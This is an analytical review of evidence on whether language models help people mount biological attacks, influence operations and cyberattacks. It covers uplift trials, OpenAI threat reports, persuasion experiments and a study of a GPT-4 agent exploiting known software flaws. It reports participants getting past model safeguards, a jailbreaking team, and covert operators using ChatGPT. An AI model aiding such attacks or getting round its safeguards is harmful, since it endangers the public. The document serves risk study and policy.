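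The other early study, from the American research organisation RAND, gave people far more time. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three play attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. The main comparison involved 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models available in the summer of 2023.

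Four experts in biology and four in security then rated each plan from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of rating into a viability score with a geometric mean, the square root of their product:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility).

This formula penalises a plan that scores poorly on either operations or biology. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, because its plan relied on mistaken biological assumptions. Its overall score was 2.37 using the geometric mean, compared with 2.88 using an ordinary average.

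Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.64). No plan in the main comparison was good enough for an attacker to use. The teams' own abilities seem to have mattered more than the model. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst plans of the exercise, although both had a model. A third extra team, skilled at jailbreaking, produced the best plan. Its score came mostly from careful reading of published research, and the graders did not put its plan through the full review that had lowered the other teams' scores.

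Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both reports may have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, but it had tested only whether they improve a written plan. RAND also tested the models with their safeguards on, and one refused many detailed questions, so a low score for that model could reflect either its safeguards or gaps in its knowledge.

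Even so, the two trials fit most of what the developers said about models in 2023. They bear out Anthropic's view that the effects were still small, and OpenAI's "insufficient condition" claim. OpenAI's claim was easy to get right, since making a weapon also requires a laboratory, which nobody expected a chatbot to provide. Meta's "marginal" is plausible for Llama 2, which was generally a weaker model than GPT-4.

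### Stronger models and larger gains on written tasks

By 2025, the results of planning exercises looked different. In Anthropic's trials, novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the novices gained notably from the models. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards in the company's policy. The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants and usually tested one model at a time.

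Their own study gave novices several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It used eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without models also had scores on four of the problem sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

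The comparison with experts should be treated cautiously because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Ten people without a scientific background did all the multiple-choice and written problems, alternating between working with and without the models, and some participants had experience in testing language models. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that members of the control group had used a chatbot elsewhere, although that would have made the measured uplift too small.

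The novices often did worse than the models did alone, so their scores may understate what a more skilful user could get from the same models. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could also serve harmful purposes.

### A trial in the laboratory

None of these studies asked anyone to do laboratory work. In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, noted that earlier tests with GPT-4 had measured only written work. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the laboratory's researchers began assessing how well GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, helps people with standard experimental tasks.

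*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Two organisations that funded the trial had representatives on its advisory board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

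The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included things they didn't need. The people who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

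The interval is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and forecasters surveyed in advance had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten successes in the model group instead of the five expected at the control group's rate.

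Other measures favoured the models. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed the step. After seeing the results, they combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that a language model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models help at all.

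The estimate of 1.42 is more informative than the headline comparison because it draws on far more successes, but it is less reliable because Hong and colleagues chose the method after the headline result proved uninformative. The estimate also describes only single tasks, and the trial left out work that a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

### Why the results disagree

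The table shows how differently the four trials were set up. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues tested models of about the same generation, but the two groups in the Zhang trial differed by a factor of about four, while those in the Hong trial hardly differed on the main measure.

| Trial | People | Safeguards on the models | What graders scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | Off for biologists, on for students | Written answers | +0.88 points out of 10 for biologists, +0.25 for students, not significant |
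| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | On | Written attack plans | −0.22 points on a 9-point scale, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | On | Answers and computer work | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Classifiers off | Physical laboratory work | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without, not significant |

A simple calculation shows how both results could be right. Let k be the chance that someone without a model finds the right information, and h the chance that they can carry it out by hand. Their chance of success is k × h. Even a perfect model that always supplied the information, but did nothing for their hands, could only raise this to h. The largest possible uplift is therefore

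h / (k × h) = 1/k.

A test built from hard questions leaves the most room for a model to improve people's results. If a question is so obscure that only one person in ten can answer it with a search engine, a model can raise the success rate by a factor of up to ten. If people have eight weeks to search and 80% of them would succeed anyway, it can raise the rate by a factor of no more than 1.25.

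The novices in the laboratory also got less out of the models than an expert might have. An experienced biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner may follow it. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in growing cells, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource; it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description.

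Biologists call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice or from a teacher and find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give it too much weight. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive years before chatbots could have helped him. The laboratory trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected that task to depend on mentoring. But only 5 of the 76 completed the whole sequence, so learning one skill from public sources is much easier than combining several.

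Anthropic's post predicted that the help available from an unprotected model would grow quickly and could become a real risk within two to three years. The evidence supports this forecast only for written and computer-based work. Trials of 2023 models found that they gave little or no help, and two years later novices with models were outscoring experts.

Amodei's stronger claim, that models might fill in all the missing pieces, cannot be tested yet. The laboratory trial ended four weeks into the period he named, and the models plainly had not filled in everything by then, because they often went wrong on DNA assembly. His forecast would seem overstated if the early end of his range were taken literally, but he allowed for another year, in which models kept improving, and he spoke of a risk rather than a certainty. A similar laboratory trial with models from the summer of 2026, and enough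 participants to detect a doubling, would come close to settling the question.

### Why developers tightened safeguards anyway

Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards nine months before Hong and colleagues published their trial results. OpenAI gave its own "High" designation for biological and chemical capability in July 2025, while the trial was still running. Both companies acted without evidence that a model had helped a novice succeed in a laboratory.

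OpenAI had already given a reason for acting early in its report on the 2024 trial. Scientists usually design statistical tests to avoid false positives, in which they announce an effect that isn't there. With a dangerous model, the worse mistake may be a false negative. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, such as refusing a vaccine researcher's question, and L the loss if a dangerous model goes out without them. If the safeguards would prevent that loss, they are worth having whenever the probability p that the model is dangerous satisfies

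p > C / L.

If the loss is 100 times the cost, a probability of just over 1% is enough to justify the safeguards. Waiting for a statistically significant result would mean leaving them off until the evidence was much stronger than this. The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows L, the size of the loss, and a large enough guess can justify almost any restriction. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem when it wrote that nobody had yet established how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

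Critics of the warnings answer that only marginal risk should count, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in 2024. A frightening answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of added risk if a search engine gives the same one. The early trials largely support the critics. Mouton and colleagues found that the worrying answers they collected generally matched information already online. OpenAI was surprised by how easily its participants found dangerous material without a model, and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to hold attackers back.

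Anthropic accepted the same standard in 2023, when its post called for repeated measurements of how much faster people could cause harm with a model than with a search engine. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the measurements show and how long they stay valid. A marginal risk close to zero for GPT-4 is weak evidence about later models. Zhang and colleagues also measured marginal risk when they found a fourfold gain, since their control group had the internet.

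The record of past attacks also seems to support the critics. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 entries covering 50 years in the Global Terrorism Database, about one in 5,800. These attacks killed an average of 0.25 people. If chatbots had made biological attacks much easier, one might expect the number to have risen.

These attacks are too rare, however, to answer the question within a few years. Thirty-six attacks in 50 years is 0.72 a year, or about two every three years. If chatbots doubled that rate, the expected number in three years would be 4.3. There would still be about a 19% chance of two or fewer, which would look like an ordinary period, assuming that attacks occur independently of one another. Counting attacks also does not measure their size. Most of the danger that Amodei described lies in a single large-scale attack, and 50 years of small ones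 tell us little about how likely that is.

Trials are better evidence here than incident counts because they can measure a change in people's abilities before anyone uses those abilities. They don't account for the attacker's intentions, the purchase of equipment or the chance of getting caught. They also don't show who can obtain a model without safeguards, though Anthropic warned in 2023 that attackers might adapt openly available models once they became capable enough.

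## Disinformation: providers' threat reports and persuasion experiments

An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort to sway public opinion through deceptive accounts or content. These operations are much more common than biological attacks, so researchers can study real cases as well as experiments. OpenAI has studied 30 of them since early 2024, according to *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* by CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site.

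The GPT-4 system card warned that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists, that bad actors could use it to mislead people, and that large amounts of false content could cast doubt on all information. Such doubt would let a politician caught on tape, for example, claim that the tape is fake, an effect the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend.

OpenAI's red teamers found that GPT-4 could suggest plausible ways to set two factions against each other and, given personal details about a target, write realistic messages to that person. OpenAI also cited experiments in which political appeals by GPT-3, an earlier model, were nearly as effective as those written by people. OpenAI expected hallucinations to make GPT-4 less useful to propagandists when reliability mattered.

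Meta's red team for Llama 2 included specialists in election fraud and social media misinformation. However, the Llama 2 paper mentions misinformation only briefly, and too generally to check against what happened.

### How investigators build a threat report

OpenAI's investigators look for patterns in how an account behaves over time rather than judging single exchanges (OpenAI, 2025). They then search the public internet for text the account generated. *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case in which investigators matched a batch of comments from one ChatGPT account to posts by six accounts on X. A social media company could have seen the six accounts, but not that their text came from the same ChatGPT account.

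This method only works for what passes through the provider's own service. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian-origin operation that tried to make YouTube videos with other companies' tools. The method also misses anything done with a private copy of Llama 2.

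Nobody knows how many operations go undetected. OpenAI's 30 cases would imply 60 operations in total if it catches half of those that use its models, and 300 if it catches a tenth. The ones it catches may also be unusually careless, since someone who asks only for an occasional translation leaves much less evidence. Russian operators exposed in October 2026 had used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get them caught.

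Groups named in these reports may also dispute the findings. In August 2026, OpenAI linked the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an Israel-based think tank, to operators in Russia. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was illegitimate. Fortune (2026) cast doubt on that denial, reporting that the institute's site used an author's name without her knowledge and listed experts who had died before the institute was founded.

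OpenAI benefits if readers of its threat reports conclude that it is vigilant and that the misuse it missed or stopped did little damage. It had a more specific interest in June 2026, when it reported that accounts probably based in China had tried to inflame opposition to American data centres. OpenAI was raising money to build such centres at the time. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI was "not a neutral party", but added that the report did not blame foreign propaganda for the opposition.

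Operators also have reasons to exaggerate. The Russians exposed in October asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. An Iranian operation exposed in the same report used a deceptive calculation to measure its social media impact, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Claims of success in an operation's internal reports therefore need outside confirmation.

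### What operators used ChatGPT for

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, covered five operations. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* lists two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by STOIC, an Israeli company. None of the five relied on AI-generated content alone. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators produce more material and translate it better, but that they still struggled to reach people with it in a credible way.

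Later reports describe much the same thing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has four influence cases, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) has two. These numbers don't show a trend, because OpenAI chooses which cases to include in each report.

Much of the work was clerical. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes requests for code to automate logins, help formatting lists of usernames, and polished work reports. The Burke Institute's operators had ChatGPT write posts promoting their site and remove wording that might identify them as Russian speakers. They did not need ChatGPT to write the articles, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI sampled 36 of these and found 34 copied from real academics.

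Ordinary requests like these are hard for a model to refuse because their purpose isn't obvious. The GPT-4 card shows GPT-4-launch declining to write a Facebook comment that would recruit someone to al-Qaeda, where the purpose is clear from the request. It is not clear when someone asks only for corrections to an article's English. In a case from February 2026, ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the same person had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

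### How far the operations reached

OpenAI rates each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company. The scale's six categories measure how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the material gets | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, without spreading beyond the original community | "Tech and Tariffs", from China |
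| 2 | Several platforms without spreading further, or one platform with some spread | "Data Center Bandwagon", from China, and the Iranian operation's comments |
| 3 | Spreads to new communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Appears in established news media | The Iranian operation's articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or repeat it | The Russian operation in Latin America |
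| 6 | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None |

Both of the highest grades come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", is especially informative because its operators tried two methods. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to refine articles and draft pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets. They also generated social media comments, which typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. Publication in the outlets gave the operators an audience they could not reach through those accounts.

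The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category 5. Its operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's professed supporters from entering the country.

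This is a real political effect, but the language model may have contributed little to it. KJZZ reports that making fake material was a minority of the operators' work with AI, most of which was writing memos to their superiors. The operation also ran a sham research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what it published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

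The grade also doesn't measure how many people saw the material or changed their minds. One politician's remark can lift an operation to Category 5, while a rumour that millions read on a single platform might stay in Category 2. OpenAI's series therefore shows that, with two clear exceptions late in 2026, the operations it caught seldom spread far, but it doesn't show how much they changed opinion.

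OpenAI correctly warned that bad actors would use its models to mislead people. Within about a year of GPT-4's release, commercial firms and supporters of governments had both done so. OpenAI was less accurate about how they would use the models, because it wrote mostly about persuasive content and didn't mention the office work that took up much of the operators' time. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports OpenAI's conclusion that AI made the two groups faster and more fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those of operations before generative AI.

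### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments suggest that AI-written propaganda can be persuasive, although the threat reports might suggest otherwise. The largest comparison with skilled humans, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work.

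In the first three of four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then talked by text with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group talked with a chatbot about something non-political. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants' views compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

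| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. To coach them, Hackenburg and colleagues let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the first two experiments, no individual human had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI average.

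The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the size of the effect was closely related to the number of checkable claims (R² = 0.89), and less closely to the number of accurate ones (R² = 0.75).

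In these conversations, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which contradicts OpenAI's 2023 view that hallucinations could make GPT-4 less effective for propagandists. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Mistakes may still hurt a propagandist who needs the reader's trust for years, but probably not one who needs it for only a quarter of an hour.

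The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI model or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised 21.3 pence more per person than the control condition, and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

Most of the change in attitudes wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

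The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists, although less of it concerns GPT-4 itself than these results might suggest. The experiments used models from 2024 or later, so they show that chatbots can be this persuasive and have since passed the level OpenAI described. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on older systems, including a study of GPT-4, suggesting that chatbots could match or surpass ordinary members of the public. The Iranian articles also fit the claim closely, because a human operator and a chatbot together produced work that real editors published. OpenAI has nevertheless dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks.

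### Why persuasive models can have small audiences

The experiments and the threat reports measure different parts of the same process. A campaign's total effect on opinion is roughly

N × a × e,

where N is the number of people who come across the message, a is the proportion who pay attention to it, and e is the average change among those who do. Hackenburg and colleagues measured e. They paid people about £12 an hour to take part, which took care of N and a. An influence operation has to find willing readers for itself.

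Even if a fake comment moved each of its 50 readers by 12.9 points, as much as a full conversation with an AI did, the total shift would be 645 points. A newspaper article that moved 100,000 readers by only a tenth of a point each would produce a total shift of 10,000. This difference in audience size is why the Iranian operators did better with articles than with comments, even though they used ChatGPT for both.

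The models also lose their main advantage in a short comment. They persuaded best with long replies full of claims, over several turns, and did no better than coached debaters when limited to about 55 words at a time. Few people read a 294-word comment from a stranger under a post on X. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note of their own results that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does.

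Because the effect decays, a lasting change would take even more conversations. If one conversation leaves a change of 1.9 points after ten months, moving the average opinion of 10 million voters by one point for that long would take about 5.3 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, that is more than 1.2 million hours. The computer time may be affordable, but voters would also have to spend those hours in conversation.

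Chatbot providers don't need to find an audience, because people already come to them. ChatGPT has about a billion users, five times as many as in 2024, according to Myers's *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*. In a survey of American voters by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information in an AI search summary, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026).

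Hackenburg and colleagues therefore worry about the companies that supply persuasive models as well as the people who use them, since a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. OpenAI covered this possibility when it warned in its card that persuasive language models could partly shape society's future views, but it put the warning in a discussion of bad actors. An ordinary assistant with a slight political lean could have a larger effect than any of the 30 operations, and no threat report would record it, because nobody would have broken the provider's rules.

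### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Elections offer a partial test of the claim about society, because researchers watch them closely. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the French and European Union elections combined. It found no evidence that such material had measurably changed the result of that year's American presidential election, but it attributed this mostly to a lack of data on voters' behaviour.

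Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that the magazine WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. For the deceptive uses, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and concluded that it would have been low. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. *Evaluating the Propensity of Generative AI for Producing Harmful Disinformation* (2024), which tested how easily people without technical skill could produce such material, acknowledged that AI-assisted operations seemed to have had limited impact on the American vote.

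All these counts depend on someone recognising the content as AI-made. People notice a strange video of a candidate, but hardly anyone can tell that GPT-4 wrote a competent paragraph. The studies are therefore better evidence about deepfakes than about the written propaganda OpenAI had in mind.

AI content became much more common in the 2026 American midterm campaign. The Standard reports that before the vote on 3 November, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project called its new count "almost certainly" too low.

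Most of the prominent examples came from the campaigns themselves, so they were not influence operations in the sense used here. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes an advertisement by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which an AI-generated James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, recites social media posts that Talarico had written years earlier. The words "AI generated" appeared in small type in a corner. OpenAI's card warned about "bad actors", but readers would be unlikely to think that this included a national party advertising under its own name.

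### Whether false content has made people doubt true content

The liar's dividend depends on people rejecting genuine material, so a count of successful fakes does not measure it. Suppose viewers cannot tell real clips from fabricated ones. If the fabricated share of the clips they see rises from 1% to 20%, their confidence in a genuine recording should fall from 99% to 80%, even if no fake ever fools anyone. Someone shown in a real recording can then deny it more plausibly.

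There are signs of conditions that could lead people to reject genuine recordings more often. After immigration agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, AI-made pictures and clips of both killings spread within hours. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* reports that news media and at least one American lawmaker circulated a fabricated image of Pretti on his knees with a gun at his head. The article also says such material overwhelmed verified reporting, but it gives no measurements. Testing whether people are becoming more likely to reject genuine recordings would require showing them such recordings every year and tracking how often they reject them.

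The damage may also be delayed. OpenAI found its first Category 5 operation two and a half years after it began publishing reports, and Nimmo had warned against complacency in 2024. Fewer people are now looking for such operations. Myers reports that Meta and other platforms have cut the teams that police election disinformation, and that the Trump administration dismantled the government teams that worked on foreign interference. OpenAI and Anthropic set up election "war rooms" for the midterms, but these mainly monitor the companies' own products. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says in WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025) that operators aim to spread their efforts over many elections, which makes them harder to detect.

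On the evidence so far, the claim about society is overstated, because the harm has been smaller and slower to arrive than a warning about the whole information environment suggested. Text from language models did not visibly disrupt the 2024 elections, and the clearest cases of confusion since then involve images and video. This conclusion is less certain than those on capability and use, because the election studies could miss a gradual loss of trust. A repeated survey that found people increasingly dismissing genuine evidence would overturn the conclusion.

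## Cyberattacks: capability tests and recorded attacks

In a cyberattack, the attacker usually studies possible targets, gets into a network by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw, moves from one machine to another, and then copies or locks data. These stages need different skills, so a model can help with one stage but not another.

OpenAI rated GPT-4 on most of these stages in its card. It found the model useful for drafting phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, and for explaining some vulnerabilities, the flaws attackers exploit. GPT-4 could also speed up tasks such as summarising stolen data. But it hallucinated and could take in only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI wrote that the model did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities or finding a way around a network, and was worse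 than those tools at discovering new flaws.

Outside security experts who tested GPT-4 found that it "performed poorly" at building exploits, even for vulnerabilities that had already been identified. In phishing, it struggled to list targets or use recent information, but it wrote realistic messages once a person supplied some background.

OpenAI described GPT-4's cyber abilities as "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models, but said the model continued a trend of potentially lowering the cost of certain steps in an attack. Its examples were social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines) and improvements to existing security tools.

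### GPT-4 with tools

About a year after GPT-4's release, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported a well-known test of the exploit claim. The researchers turned GPT-4 into an agent, a model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. The agent could browse websites, search the web, type commands, edit files and run code. The program connecting GPT-4 to these tools was 91 lines long.

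Fang and colleagues tested the agent on 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that the owner of a particular system has not yet fixed. The researchers could run all the affected software in an isolated environment, and the agent could read a description of each flaw.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open models, including three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, exploited none. Two open-source vulnerability scanners also exploited none, although they could not run on several of the flaws and weren't built to carry out attacks by themselves.

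Single attempts with GPT-4 succeeded only 40% of the time. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.4 and k = 5, this comes to 92%, close to the 87% that Fang and colleagues observed. An attacker who can keep trying after several failures is therefore much more likely to succeed than the 40% rate for a single attempt. Each attempt cost $3.52, so the average cost per success was $3.52 / 0.4, or $8.80. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, which they estimated by assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, without timing anyone.

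Without descriptions of the 15 flaws, GPT-4 correctly identified five and exploited only one of those. This fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was poor at discovering new vulnerabilities.

The sample of 15 flaws is also small. The 95% confidence interval for 13 successes out of 15 is about 62% to 96%, and it applies to other flaws only if these 15 are representative. They may not be, because Fang and colleagues had to leave out closed-source software and any flaw they could not reproduce.

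### Whether GPT-4 wrote the exploits or found them

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, argued that the agent had probably copied its exploits. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and all linked from the National Vulnerability Database. An agent with web search could have retrieved them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

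Rohlf could not check what the agent had done, because Fang and colleagues had not released their prompts, code or the model's outputs. OpenAI had asked them to withhold the prompts. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had worked as an intelligent scanner that joined existing pieces together, and that this was useful automation but not a new hacking ability. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* agreed.

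Rohlf is probably right that GPT-4 invented little. But copying does not explain why GPT-3.5 scored zero, since Fang and colleagues ran all ten models in the same framework. An agent has to find an exploit, adapt it to the site and keep going when something breaks. One successful attack took 100 steps, 70 of them just to navigate the website. GPT-4 could do this and GPT-3.5 could not, which is hard to reconcile with "not vastly superior". The website's owner would also suffer the same damage whether the exploit was original or copied.

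Some later accounts of the study omit its caveats. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the shift "qualitative" and contrasts GPT-4's 87% with 0% for commercial scanners, although the scanners in the study were open-source. By contrast, the abstract of a follow-up study, which Schneier reproduces in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, acknowledges that agents still performed poorly on flaws they had not been told about. It also reports that teams of agents could exploit some of these flaws.

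In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI mentions no tools when describing its own cyber tests, although it describes a red teamer connecting the model to search and purchasing tools for a chemistry task. With tools, a model can run its exploit code, read the error message and try again, instead of having to write a working exploit without running it. A test without tools therefore measures the minimum the model can do, and anyone with a little programming skill can get more out of it by adding them.

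Some of the improvement in this comparison may have come from a newer model rather than from the tools. Fang and colleagues give 6 November 2023 as their model's knowledge cutoff, so they cannot have used the version that OpenAI released in March 2023.

The claim that GPT-4 was poor at building exploits was correct if it means writing new ones unaided. The broader claim that GPT-4 added nothing to existing exploitation tools understated its ability. With public information and a short program, GPT-4 automated work that the scanners could not do.

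### Recorded attacks in 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published findings from joint research on five state-linked hacking groups that had used language models. Microsoft's account was *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). Two of the groups had ties to China, and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to SecureWorld (2024), the groups used the models for reconnaissance, social engineering, writing scripts and avoiding detection. People still ran the attacks, and the models offered little that existing tools did not.

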